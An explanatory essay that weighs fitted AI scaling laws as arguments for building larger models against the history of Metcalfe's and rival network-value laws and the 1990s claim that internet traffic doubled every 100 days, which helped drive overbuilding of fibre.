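# Scaling Curves as Arguments for Building Larger AI, Compared with the Laws of Network Value

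## What does a fitted curve say, and what must be added before it says "build bigger"?

A scaling curve is a formula, fitted to data, that describes how a measured quantity changes as a system gets larger. During the internet boom of the 1990s, people used such formulas to argue for building communication networks on a very large scale, and people now use them to argue the same for artificial intelligence.

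In the network case, the formula was Metcalfe's law, named after Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet. Under this law, a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of users. If costs rise only in proportion to the number of users, a network that loses money while it is small must become worth more than it costs if it grows large enough, which is a reason to grow quickly and put off profit. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (2006), entrepreneurs, venture capitalists and engineers believed the law throughout the boom, and it justified "the mad rush for growth and the neglect of profitability".

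In the AI case, the formula, called an AI scaling law, relates a language model's loss to its size, training data or training compute. Loss is the model's error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as betting that computing power will continue to matter. Meta had announced plans to spend $65 billion and OpenAI $500 billion, mainly on data centres, their chips and the power to run them. The report calls investment on this scale "a bet on uncertain returns".

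### How to read a power law

Both formulas rest on the power law, a relation of the form y = a × x^b. The coefficient a sets the level of y (it is the value of y when x is 1), and the exponent b sets how fast y changes as x grows. Take an imaginary system whose error follows y = 100 × x^(−0.1), where x is its size:

| Size x | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error y | 100 | 79.4 | 63.1 | 50.1 |
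| log₁₀ of x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| log₁₀ of y | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Every tenfold increase in size reduces the error by about a fifth. On ordinary axes, the curve drops steeply and then seems to flatten. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the points lie on a straight line, because taking logarithms turns the formula into log y = log a + b × log x. The slope of that line is the exponent b, here −0.1.

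Each step to the right on such a chart multiplies the size by ten, which is easy to forget when a straight line looks like steady progress. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026), halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times the resources, where α is the exponent without its minus sign. With α at 0.1, that is 1,024 times. Under Metcalfe's exponent of 2, ten times the users bring a hundred times the value. Metcalfe's formula therefore implies that returns improve with size, whereas the AI formula implies that each further reduction in loss takes more resources than the last. An argument for building bigger AI must add that small reductions are worth a great deal.

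Curves fitted to AI models usually include an extra term for a floor that the loss cannot go below, however large the model, because text is never perfectly predictable. Only the part of the loss above the floor follows a power law, and only over a middle range. With very little data the loss stays on a plateau, and near the floor it flattens again. Zhao and Ren say the exponent describes the measured family of models over the measured interval.

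### Matching old points and predicting new ones

Fitting a curve means choosing the numbers in a formula so that the curve passes as close as possible to the existing data points. Statisticians call how closely they match the in-sample fit. Extrapolation uses the curve beyond the range of those points, and the natural way to test it is out of sample, by fitting the curve without some of the larger systems and checking whether it predicts them.

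A close fit at the measured sizes guarantees little about larger ones. A rival to the imaginary formula above, y = 20 + 80 × x^(−0.13), has a floor of 20. Between sizes 1 and 100, the two differ by at most about 1.4 percent, which a little noise in the measurements would hide. At a size of roughly ten million, the original formula gives an error of 20 and the rival gives 30. If the rival is right, no size will meet a target of 20.

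Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, built an artificial data set on which two curves both came within 1 percent of the best possible fit. At 300 times the range of the data, the two disagreed by a factor of 74.6 about the compute needed to reach the same loss. Something similar happens with real training runs. They fitted four sets of runs from the literature by the usual method, then looked for other curves that matched the points at least as well. These differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arises because the usual method often stops short of the best fit, so the data alone would leave a narrower range. Even so, a forecaster who publishes only the curve that the software returned hides the choice among curves that fit about as well.

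The tests that AI scaling laws have passed extend less far beyond the fitted data. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, a 2026 paper on training with limited data, fitted a law that predicted three runs well, each with twice the compute of any run used in the fit. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and it still held at 268 million. When they repeated the exercise on independent batches of runs, however, the curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, because each batch gave a different estimate of the floor. The floor also mattered for choosing between two model designs. The design that did worse in the tests would eventually overtake the other, at sizes nobody had tried, if each had its own floor, but not if they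 shared one.

Growth over time raises the same difficulty. Many things grow along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then ever more slowly towards a ceiling. While the quantity is still far below its ceiling, an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, which has no ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data determine the rate of growth but carry almost no information about where it will end. The paper constructs S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half their height, so even perfect early measurements could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to place the turning point close to the present. M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but it was still rising when the paper was written. A peer-reviewed forecast from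 July 2020 put the eventual total of COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million, but within about a year the count was at least ten times that.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, rates AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a system completes half the time. On METR's chart, time horizons rise exponentially with release date. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 leading systems released up to November 2025. The S-curve lay much closer to the points than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, though the comparison is loose because the two fits minimise different errors. It also put the date when growth would start to slow at 6 June 2025. Yet METR kept updating its chart until May 2026, and the chart still shows exponential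 growth. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) confirms this in a reanalysis. Ge and colleagues had offered their curve to show how fragile such forecasts are. They are right, and the point applies to their own curve as much as to METR's.

### Regularities and laws

The data points don't determine what happens beyond them, so confidence in an extrapolation has to come from somewhere else. The word "law" is ambiguous here because it can mean either an empirical regularity, a pattern that observations keep showing whether or not anyone knows why, or a result derived from stated assumptions. Someone extending an empirical regularity relies on conditions staying as they were, while someone extending a derived law can ask whether its assumptions still hold at the new scale.

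Zhao and Ren derive one way a power law could arise. Suppose a model learns each feature of its data the first time the feature appears, and that the importance and frequency of features fall down a ranked list as power laws with exponents β and ζ respectively. The remaining error then falls as a power of the amount of data, with exponent (β − 1)/ζ. If the list of features is finite, the error eventually falls faster than any power law. Real models don't learn every feature on first exposure, so the derivation leaves open whether the measured power law will continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a fitted power law "does not identify the mechanism by itself", and that mixtures of data, saturation or changes in a model's behaviour can all break it.

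Metcalfe's square law began with an argument. A network of n users contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which grows as n² for large n. The arithmetic is correct, but treating the number of pairs as a measure of value is an economic assumption.

### Five steps from a curve to a building

Between "this formula matches the data" and "build bigger, and first" lie five separate claims:

1. Fit: the formula matches the data. This needs enough careful measurements, and leftover errors that look like noise and show no trend.
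2. Extrapolation: the formula holds at a scale nobody has reached. Successful predictions of larger systems, made before anyone built them, are the best evidence, and a tested explanation of the pattern adds to it.
3. Proxy: the measured quantity tracks the value that people care about. Someone has to measure both, side by side and in real use, across a range of sizes.
4. Payoff: the added value exceeds the added cost, and the investor keeps enough of it. This calls for figures on costs, prices and revenue for the next enlargement, since a good average return on everything built so far can hide a poor return on the next addition.
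5. Race: it must be done first. The evidence here concerns rivals and timing, and has to show that a latecomer would lose more than it saved by waiting.

Each claim depends on the ones before it. An investor who gives each of the five claims an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 33 percent chance.

Even fitting the curve takes careful measurement. Lourie and colleagues found no scaling law among their small models when they tried 4 training configurations at each size. A law appeared with 64 configurations and was accurate with 256. A missing pattern may therefore reflect careless measurement, and a researcher who measures carefully at one size and hastily at another can distort the curve.

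A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, as revenue might for the value of a network. METR's time horizon is a proxy for what AI systems can do. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for an AI and compared this with the time it takes a person. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart. Loss is another proxy for capability. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities as long as their training data are the same, and they warn that this stops being true when the data change.

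An investment has a private value, which is what the investor earns, and a social value, which is what everyone gains or loses, including the investor. One can be positive while the other is negative. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a larger model and sells $8 billion of services with it. Its customers get $15 billion of benefit beyond what they pay, and criminals use the model for frauds that cost other people $3 billion. The company loses $2 billion, but society gains $10 billion. If revenue were $12 billion and fraud losses $20 billion, with the same benefit to customers, the company would gain $2 billion and society would lose $3 billion. The second pattern is a concern with AI because, according to Bengio and colleagues, developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks their systems create. An investor needs only positive private value, but anyone who defends the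 spending as good for the public needs positive social value.

The curve gives the least support to the claim that a company must build before its rivals. An AI scaling law relates loss to compute, and neither the year nor the number of competitors appears in it. Waiting even has an advantage, since better methods have been cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of roughly two to six a year, according to an estimate cited by Bengio and colleagues. A company that builds now needs some reason to think that customers, staff or know-how will go to whoever builds first and stay there. According to IEEE Spectrum, Metcalfe's law seemed to give 1990s slogans such as "first-mover advantage" a quantitative basis. But its formula counts a network's users without regard to when they joined or which rival they might have joined instead.

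## Where do the laws of network value come from, and what do they assume?

Metcalfe's square law has three well-known rivals. Deriving any of the four means deciding what a network gives its members, counting how much of it a network of n members provides, and assigning a value to each unit. The counting is ordinary arithmetic, but people disagree about the values, especially about whether a member's millionth possible contact is worth nearly as much as the first.

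Sarnoff's law is the simplest. It is named after David Sarnoff, who ran the American broadcasting company RCA, and it applies where one source sends the same material to everybody. Each viewer receives the same programme however many others are watching, so each new viewer adds the same value and the total grows in proportion to the number of viewers, n. This assumes that viewers gain nothing from one another, and it ignores the better programmes that a larger audience can pay for.

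### Pairs, and the price of an Ethernet card

Metcalfe's law concerns networks whose members can contact one another, for example by telephone or e-mail. Under the law, a network's value is proportional to the number of possible pairs of members, which assumes that every connection is worth the same. Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly call this assumption the big "if" in their IEEE Spectrum article against the law.

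*Increasing Returns*, an essay on network economics, quotes Metcalfe as saying that the idea of the square came to him after repeated failures to make networks work on a small scale. Around 1980 his company, 3Com, was selling Ethernet, a system for linking the computers in a building. Metcalfe (2006) recounts in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks* that he used a 35mm slide to persuade early customers to install networks larger than a "critical mass", the size at which benefits overtake costs. The technology writer George Gilder named the slide "Metcalfe's Law" in *Forbes* in 1993.

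Let C be the cost of connecting one user and A the value of one connection between users. A network of N users costs C × N and is worth A × N². Cost and value are equal when N = C/A.

The first Ethernet card that Metcalfe sold at 3Com, in 1980, cost $5,000. Suppose, for illustration, that a network of N users is worth A × N² and that A is $50. Critical mass, the size at which value equals cost, is then 100 users. A network of 50 costs $250,000 and is worth $125,000, the largest loss at any size, while a network of 200 costs $1 million and is worth $2 million. A customer disappointed by a small trial therefore had a reason to buy more cards. By 1982 the price had fallen to $1,000, which lowers critical mass to 20 users. Metcalfe says a connection cost less than $100 in 2006, and at $100 critical mass is two users.

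Equal value per connection may be a tolerable approximation in an office where most people have some business with one another. Metcalfe calls his law "a vision thing" and considers it applicable mostly to smaller networks approaching critical mass. People who later applied it to millions of internet users extrapolated far beyond the setting he devised it for, and had no fitted curve to work from.

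A more careful derivation of the square law appears in a reader's comment under *On the refutation of Metcalfe's law* (2006), a blog post by Brad Templeton, who had refereed the Spectrum article. The reader remembered it from an MIT professor named Staelin, in connection with the business case for a satellite telephone company. Suppose that S of M potential subscribers have joined, and that each subscriber tries to reach people at random. An attempt succeeds with probability S/M, so the value of the network is S × S/M, or S²/M. If M is 10,000, a network of 1,000 subscribers has a value of 100 and one of 2,000 has a value of 400.

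This version defines value clearly, which the slide did not, and it has an end point. Once everybody has joined, S/M is 1 and value can grow only as fast as the population. The assumption of random calls is also weak, and according to the same reader, people pointed this out at once. People who deal with one another tend to join the network together, so a small network can already contain most of the contacts its members want, and later arrivals add less than the square law implies.

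### Groups

Reed (1999), in *That Sneaky Exponential*, counted groups instead of pairs. David Reed, a former chief scientist of the software company Lotus, was considering networks whose members could set up their own mailing lists, chat rooms or auctions. Each of n members can be in or out of a group, which gives 2^n possible selections. Excluding the empty selection and the n selections with only one person leaves 2^n − n − 1 groups. Ten members can form 1,013 groups, twenty 1,048,555, and thirty more than a billion.

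Reed's law makes value proportional to 2^n, but Reed also counted the value of audiences and pairs. He wrote the total as an + bn² + c2^n, with the terms standing for audiences, pairs and groups, and pointed out that the last term must eventually exceed the others however small c is. *The Law of the Pack* (Reed, 2001) applied this to America Online, then a leading internet service. The value of its news and weather reports would grow as n, that of its messaging as n², and that of its chat rooms and multiplayer games as 2^n.

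The algebra is right as long as c stays fixed while N grows. With c fixed, each new member doubles the group term, so the person who joins a service with a million members adds as much group value as all the others put together. Nobody can take part in more than a tiny fraction of the possible groups, so the formula holds only if groups that never meet are also worth something.

Reed's answer to this objection applies to unused pairs as much as to unused groups. He was counting the value of potential connectivity, which he compared to a financial option, a right that can be worth money even if its owner never exercises it. His example was a telephone that can call only the emergency number 911, which people buy and hope never to use. The example shows that an unused connection can be valuable, but not that a connection to a random stranger is worth as much as one to an ambulance, or that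 each option keeps its value as the number of options rises into the millions. Reed openly presented constant value per option as a simplifying assumption.

His essay also describes a limit on how much a network can earn. Members' money and attention grow only in proportion to N, so their total spending cannot grow as fast as the value of pairs or groups. On his account, spending shifts from broadcasts to person-to-person dealings and then to groups as a network grows.

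### Ranking contacts instead of counting them

Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly replaced the assumption of equal value with Zipf's law. The linguist George Zipf found that the second most common word in a text appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. The three authors noticed a similar pattern in e-mail, where a person's k-th most frequent correspondent sends about 1/k as many messages as the most frequent one.

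If the top contact is worth 1, as in IEEE Spectrum, a member of a network of n people gets a total value of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1). This sum grows roughly as the logarithm of n. It is about 2.8 in a network of 10 people, 7.5 in a network of 1,000 and 14.4 in a network of a million. Each of the n members gets a similar amount, so the whole network is worth about n log n.

| Law | What each member gets | Extra premise | Value when 1,000 members become 2,000 |
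|---|---|---|---|
| Sarnoff, n | The same broadcast | Members gain nothing from one another | 2 times |
| Odlyzko and Tilly, n log n | Contacts in order of importance | The k-th contact is worth 1/k of the first | 2.2 times |
| Metcalfe, n² | Contact with everyone else | All contacts are worth the same | 4 times |
| Reed, 2^n | Membership of any possible group | All groups are worth the same | About 10^301 times |

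The ranking approach is more realistic, but its result depends heavily on how fast value falls down the list. If the k-th contact were worth 1/√k, each member's total would grow as the square root of n, and the network's value as n^1.5. If it were worth 1/k², no member's total could exceed about 1.64, however many people joined, and the value of a large network would grow as n. Value also grows as n if people ignore everyone below some fixed rank. Zipf's 1/k lies on the border between totals that grow without limit and totals that don't. The number of messages somebody sends is also only a proxy for what that person is worth to the recipient.

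*On the Value of a Social Network* (2008) computes the value of two standard mathematical models of social ties: small-world networks, where a few steps connect any two people, and scale-free networks, where a few members have very many ties. The results give some theoretical support to the Zipf formula, n log n, but they come from model networks and don't show what people would pay to belong to a real one.

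In *Content is not king*, Odlyzko (2005) estimated that customers paid about $0.0001 per megabyte for cable television and $3,000 per megabyte for text messages. He argued that connecting people had long been worth more than sending them professionally made material, and that media companies could overlook this because n log n grows only slightly faster than n. The prices support ranking connection above content, but they provide little evidence about whether the value of connection grows as n log n or as n², because they compare services at one time, not networks of different sizes.

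The formulas also differ on critical mass, the number of users at which a network's value covers its cost. Under Sarnoff's law there is no critical mass, because value and cost both rise in proportion to n, so a network that loses money when small loses more as it grows. Under n log n there is a critical mass, but it is much more sensitive to cost than under the square law. If each user costs ten times the value of a top contact, and a user's value is the natural logarithm of n, the network breaks even at about 22,000 users. If the cost halves, it breaks even at about 148. Under the square law, halving the cost only halves the critical mass. A firm with an expensive network would need far more users under n log n than a sales pitch based on n² would suggest, and might not have enough potential customers to get there.

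### What networks gain by joining

The n log n and n² formulas predict very different gains from a merger. If two networks have 1,048,576 (2²⁰) members each, the base-2 logarithm of each one's size is 20. Another base would change the units but not the percentages. Under n log n, each network is worth 1,048,576 × 20, or about 21 million units, and the two together are worth about 41.9 million. Merged, they have 2,097,152 members and are worth 2,097,152 × 21, or about 44 million, so each side gains 5 percent. Under n², the merged network is worth four times as much as either one alone and twice as much as the two apart, so each side gains 100 percent. That gain is the same for equal networks of any size.

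Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly used the behaviour of companies as evidence against Metcalfe's law, in an argument that *Metcalfe's Law overestimates value* (2006) excerpts at length. If joining networks created as much value as the law predicts, those that share a technology would have overwhelming reasons to merge. Yet many resisted interconnection for a long time. A gain of 5 percent is much easier to refuse, since the cost of linking up or the loss of control could outweigh it.

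They also pointed to the sizes of the networks that do connect. Suppose a network of 900,000 members joins one of 100,000. Under the square law, each member of the large network gains 100,000 contacts and each member of the small one gains 900,000. Each side gains 90 billion connections in total, so both should be equally willing to connect. Under n log n, the large network's members together gain about 95,000 units of value and the small network's members about 230,000, so the larger network gives more than it gets. They say larger networks see it this way when demanding payment.

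*The Digital Handshake*, a paper on the companies that carry long-distance internet traffic, distinguishes peering, in which two carriers exchange their own customers' traffic free of charge, from transit, in which one pays the other for a connection to the whole internet. According to Briscoe and his co-authors, only companies of roughly equal size are ever eager to interconnect.

A 2014 reply called the argument from relative size flawed. One weakness is that, in the example of the two unequal networks, the 90 billion on each side is a sum over members, but owners decide whether to connect, and they care about what they can charge. Ennis (2003) notes in *Mergers in Network Industries* that connecting to others improves a network's product and lets it raise its price. The small network's product improves far more, because its members can reach ten times as many people, while members of the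 large network can reach only a ninth more. The large network also can no longer tell customers that it offers nine times the reach of its rival. The large network's owner therefore has good reason to refuse the link, or to ask for money, even if value grows exactly as n².

That greatly weakens the evidence about who pays whom, but some of the original puzzle remains. If joining their networks doubled the total value, two owners should usually be able to find a price that left both better off, unless they could collect only a small part of that value from their customers. Templeton's examples suggest that the number of members doesn't decide whether networks connect. By 2006 a connected e-mail system had entirely replaced the separate ones, while instant-messaging services, which also link people in pairs, had mostly remained separate.

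### When new members make a network worse

In all four formulas, a network's value rises without limit as it adds users. *Confronting the Limits of Networks*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives reason to doubt this, noting that an average American's telephone service would not become much more valuable if everyone in China and India suddenly had a phone. On networks where people share songs or goods, newcomers eventually bring only what others have already brought. Some newcomers make a network worse, for example by sending junk e-mail.

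Templeton, in *The Opposite of Metcalfe's Law*, went further and argued that total value can fall as membership grows. Both unwanted and worthwhile messages increase until there are more than anybody can read. Nobody can take in 500 well-argued opinions on one topic. Quarrels also spread more easily in a large group, where members are less likely to know each other. He suggested that the probability of quarrels might rise with the square of the membership, in which case the pairs Metcalfe counted as possible connections would also be possible quarrels.

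Templeton's most instructive example is a forum where people ask questions. Suppose each member has a 1 percent chance of knowing a given answer. With 100 members, the chance that somebody knows it is 63 percent, and with 500 it is over 99 percent. Another thousand members can barely raise that chance, but they add their own questions, so the people who know the answers have more to read through and may leave. As the forum grew, its value would rise and then fall. Templeton left the shape of that curve to further research.

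Moderators and filters can hold the decline back. In *On the refutation of Metcalfe's law*, Templeton observed that the most useful tools show a reader less of the network, and that heavy filtering makes the network more like a publishing channel. He said that not every network has the problem of too many worthwhile messages, though he thought mobile phones were beginning to produce it.

Metcalfe conceded in 1998 that the law might be too optimistic for very large networks. In 2006 he suggested, and invited somebody to investigate, that A, the value per connection, might fall once N passed some size, perhaps fast enough to outweigh the growth in N².

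Conceding that A can vary freely with N makes the square law compatible with any curve. If A falls in proportion to 1/N, then A × N² grows as N, which is Sarnoff's law. If A falls in proportion to (log N)/N, value grows as N log N, as Metcalfe's critics proposed. If A falls faster than 1/N², the network loses value as it grows, as Templeton expected of some online communities. The square law therefore gives a definite prediction only when someone has measured A at several network sizes.

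Metcalfe remarked in 2006 that, unlike Moore's law on the complexity of computer chips, his own law had never been evaluated numerically, "certainly not by me". Nobody, including the Spectrum authors, had estimated the constant A or fitted a curve to the sizes and values of actual networks, and Metcalfe challenged them to prove n log n that way. Templeton complained that their draft contained no example of a network that anyone had actually valued by any of these formulas. The dispute continued with almost no data until 2013.

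## How did network laws and growth curves enter investment decisions in the 1990s?

Metcalfe's slide compared a network's cost with its value to help customers decide how many Ethernet cards to buy. George Gilder left out the cost when he named Metcalfe's law in 1993. In *Metcalf's Law and Legacy*, he wrote that connecting n machines, whether computers, telephones or cars, yields n squared "potential value", and asked readers to imagine linking tens of millions of computers.

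Gilder also pointed to the stock market, where the 15 largest listed computer networking companies had a combined value of about $22 billion, and he credited Metcalfe's idea with "scores of billions of dollars in global wealth". He couldn't have calculated that figure from the formula, because nobody had estimated A, the value of one connection. He offered the law as the reason for existing market values.

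A business plan could use the law to promise value that didn't exist yet. Suppose a start-up spends $100 on each user, and its founders assume that each connection is worth a hundredth of a cent. The network then breaks even at one million users, and at two million it is worth $400 million against a cost of $200 million. Losses along the way therefore look like progress. If a connection is really worth a thousandth of a cent, the network breaks even only at ten million users. Nobody had measured A, the value of a connection, so founders could choose a figure that put the break-even point wherever investors would tolerate it.

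Sam Thacker, a reader commenting on Metcalfe's 2006 essay, recalled having "always enjoyed" using Metcalfe's and Moore's laws in business plans, and thought they didn't have to be exactly right to be relevant. Thacker added that venture capitalists might have invested billions of dollars less if they hadn't believed Metcalfe. According to Templeton's summary of a draft by Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly, the real damage came from people who took the laws more seriously than their inventors did and used them as a formula for business.

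Metcalfe wrote that he was present when Vice President Al Gore mentioned the law in a commencement address at MIT, and that by promoting it he had helped Gore inflate the internet bubble. "I am not sorry," he added, and he closed by inviting readers to help inflate the next one. His memory is the only evidence that Gore cited the law. MIT published the text of the address, which Gore gave on 7 June 1996, as *Gore sees growing need to unite 'two cultures'*. The text doesn't mention the law, though Gore may have departed from it. In the text, Gore used a computer with many processors as a metaphor for democracy.

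### Doubling every 100 days

Another growth curve of the period had time on its horizontal axis instead of users. In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote in *The Emerging Digital Economy* that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days", or growing about 12.6-fold each year. The report attributed the figure to UUNet, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom and one of the largest carriers of long-distance internet traffic. The department's source was a white paper from the company Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell, UUNet's chief scientist.

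Later accounts soon dropped the attribution. The Associated Press reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days, "the government said". Reed Hundt, a former Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chairman, wrote in a 2000 book, without giving a source, that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Galbi (2000), an FCC economist, observed in *Growth in the "New Economy"* that such claims had expanded "in generality and authority with repetition and distance from the source".

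Odlyzko (2010) reviewed the record in *off-topic*, a thread on a mailing list for network operators. He found that for most of the period from 1997 to 2001, O'Dell and the WorldCom executive John Sidgmore were describing only UUNet's capacity, which is how much its links could carry, rather than traffic. When the engineer Robert Lucky asked Sidgmore about traffic growth at a 1998 conference, Sidgmore answered with capacity growth, and neither man seems to have noticed. At the end of 2000, O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling every year while capacity grew eightfold.

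Even the capacity figure was generous. According to a UUNet source whom Galbi cites at second hand, the company multiplied link speed by link length, so extending a 100-mile network to 1,000 miles at the same speed counted as tenfold growth. Odlyzko (2002) noted in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* that O'Dell spoke of tenfold annual growth at a talk in May 2000 while his slides showed about sevenfold.

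The company contributed to the public's mistake. Galbi cites a news report that Sidgmore said in June 2000 that UUNet's American traffic had grown 750 percent a year since 1995. In September 2000 Kevin Boyne, UUNet's chief operating officer, said that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years.

Odlyzko estimated that traffic on American internet backbones, the main long-distance routes, grew far more slowly than doubling every 100 days. The table compares his estimates with what traffic would have been if his lower figure for 1997 had doubled at that rate. All figures are in terabytes (trillions of bytes) for the month of December.

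| Year | Odlyzko's estimate | 2,500 doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2,500 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 31,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 390,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 4.9 million |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 62 million |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 | 780 million |

Traffic grew about 32-fold in five years, against some 310,000-fold at the famous rate.

The claim was roughly true in 1995 and 1996. Odlyzko put December traffic at 16.3 terabytes in 1994 and 1,500 in 1996, a 92-fold rise, or a doubling about every 112 days. Traffic had doubled about once a year before then, and it returned to that rate in 1997, before the Commerce Department published its report. Anyone who used the figure in 1998 was extrapolating from two unusual years.

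Odlyzko found a precedent in the railway boom of the 1840s, when promoters hired "traffic takers" to estimate demand for planned lines. One of them went to a town in Wiltshire on the day of its fair and counted the sheep. He assumed the same number for every day of the year, doubled or trebled it for "development", and calculated that sheep alone would earn the line 15 percent.

Odlyzko's own numbers are uncertain, because no public data covered the whole internet after 1995. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko started from the five largest public exchange points, where carriers passed traffic to one another. These handled about 1,200 terabytes a month at the end of 1997. Coffman and Odlyzko guessed that half of all backbone traffic never left its carrier's own network, and that 40 percent of the rest crossed at private exchange points. That would leave about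 30 percent of the total for the public ones, which implies a total of 4,000 terabytes a month. Different guesses would change this estimate a good deal, but they would change the growth rate only if the shares shifted quickly.

In a separate series in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018), total internet traffic rose about 71-fold from 1997 to 2002. That is twice the growth in Odlyzko's figures, but less than 1/4,000 of the growth implied by the 100-day doubling claim.

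Coffman and Odlyzko published their correction in October 1998, six months after the Commerce report. A sceptic could also have tested the claim with simple arithmetic. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that doubling every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000 would have multiplied traffic by almost 17 million. With 500 million users, that would have meant an average of 1.5 million bits per second per user, around the clock. Most users had modems that carried no more than 28,000 bits per second, and they were online for less than an hour a day.

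The people best placed to correct the figure mostly kept quiet. Odlyzko collected their recollections in 2010. Engineers at small internet providers had often believed the claim because their own traffic was growing very fast, in one case a thousandfold in two years. Veterans at the large carriers were sure by the late 1990s that it was false, but some didn't want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders, and the carrier Genuity stayed silent for fear of looking as if it was losing market share.

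At the end of 2000, Odlyzko met the managers of AT&T's internet service, who had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, and convinced them that it only doubled. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold, so the company was gaining on its rivals, yet many of those present seemed disappointed. The belief that AT&T was falling behind had been a good argument for a bigger budget.

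### Fibre for traffic that never came

Companies that laid optical fibre had to forecast demand, and a doubling of internet traffic every 100 days made almost any amount of building look too small. Odlyzko reports in *Internet growth* that James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3 Communications, met financial analysts to discuss the third quarter of 2000 and cited the doubling of traffic every three or four months as proof that the supply of American fibre could not meet demand within the next few years. Jack Grubman, a telecommunications analyst, had called the shares of companies that sold network capacity "good values at any price since nobody can predict the true demand".

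In his 2002 slides, Odlyzko identified two mistakes in the forecasts. Planners assumed an astronomical growth rate for internet traffic, then applied it to the entire long-distance network. At the end of 1997, the internet used only about 10 percent of the bandwidth in American long-distance networks. Telephone calls used 45 percent and were growing by 10 percent a year, and private data lines used the other 45 percent and were growing by 40 percent a year. With the internet portion doubling every year, total demand at these rates grows about fourfold in four years, which is the growth Odlyzko reported for 1997 to 2001. If the internet portion had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold.

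Potential capacity grew about 500-fold over the same four years. Builders increased the miles of long-distance fibre fivefold, and new equipment that sends many wavelengths of light down a single strand raised the capacity of each strand about a hundredfold. Better equipment therefore produced most of the glut and could have met the extra demand many times over without any new fibre. By 2002 a single strand could carry 800 billion bits per second, more than twice the traffic on all American internet backbones.

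The timing fits the idea that the claim encouraged fibre construction. In Galbi's data, long-distance fibre grew by only 8 percent in 1998, so most of the fivefold increase probably came later, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same cables. But other things encouraged construction in those years, including what McKinsey consultants called an "era of cheap and accessible capital".

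Internet shares fell before the fibre companies failed. Demers and Lev (2000), in *A Rude Awakening*, report that a leading index of Internet shares lost about 45 percent between February and May 2000. Estimates of the sector's total value fell from $1.3 trillion before the decline to $843 billion in June. By the end of 2002, investors had stopped financing telecommunications companies and many carriers, including WorldCom, were bankrupt. The loss in share values was partly a transfer, since people who had sold early kept their gains, but the money spent on unneeded fibre was a loss to society as a whole, at least until somebody found a use for the fibre.

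Much of that fibre was "dark", meaning it had no equipment attached to send light through it. Odlyzko thought people should now treat long-distance fibre as free. At 2002 prices, carrying all American backbone traffic would have cost about $2 billion a year, in a market for internet connections worth about $15 billion. A household with broadband would have added about $3 a month in backbone costs. Traffic grew about 119-fold between 2002 and 2014 in the series from *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, but companies with debts to pay in 2002 couldn't wait that long for customers.

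Internet users could therefore gain from an investment that ruined the investors. The economist Randall Morck argues more generally that stock markets prone to bubbles in new technology may support prosperity even though the last investors to arrive earn little. The fibre glut is a reasonable but incomplete example, because a full account would have to subtract the value of what the same money could have built elsewhere.

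### Curves fitted to share prices

Neither the square law nor the traffic claim came from a careful fit to internet shares, but some analysts did fit curves to them. In December 1999, *Analyst Discovers the Order In Internet Stocks Valuations* (Ip, 1999) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* on work by Michael Mauboussin, chief investment strategist at the bank Credit Suisse First Boston, and two colleagues. They ranked about 400 internet companies by market value and plotted value against rank on logarithmic axes. The points followed a power law. America Online, ranked first, had 92 percent of the value the power law predicted, Yahoo 91 percent, Amazon 64 percent and Priceline, ranked eighteenth, 101 percent. The team found no pattern as consistent in the eight other sectors they examined.

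Mauboussin attributed the pattern to network effects, in which a site becomes more useful as more people visit it, so that a few sites end up with nearly all the business. He pointed to research at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory in which the top 1 percent of websites received 56 percent of usage. Andrew Sterge, a mathematician who ran an investment firm, suspected that the pattern was a coincidence, since people had searched market data in hundreds of ways and would sometimes find a pattern by chance. He also noted that Charles Schwab, in third place, was worth far less than the line predicted.

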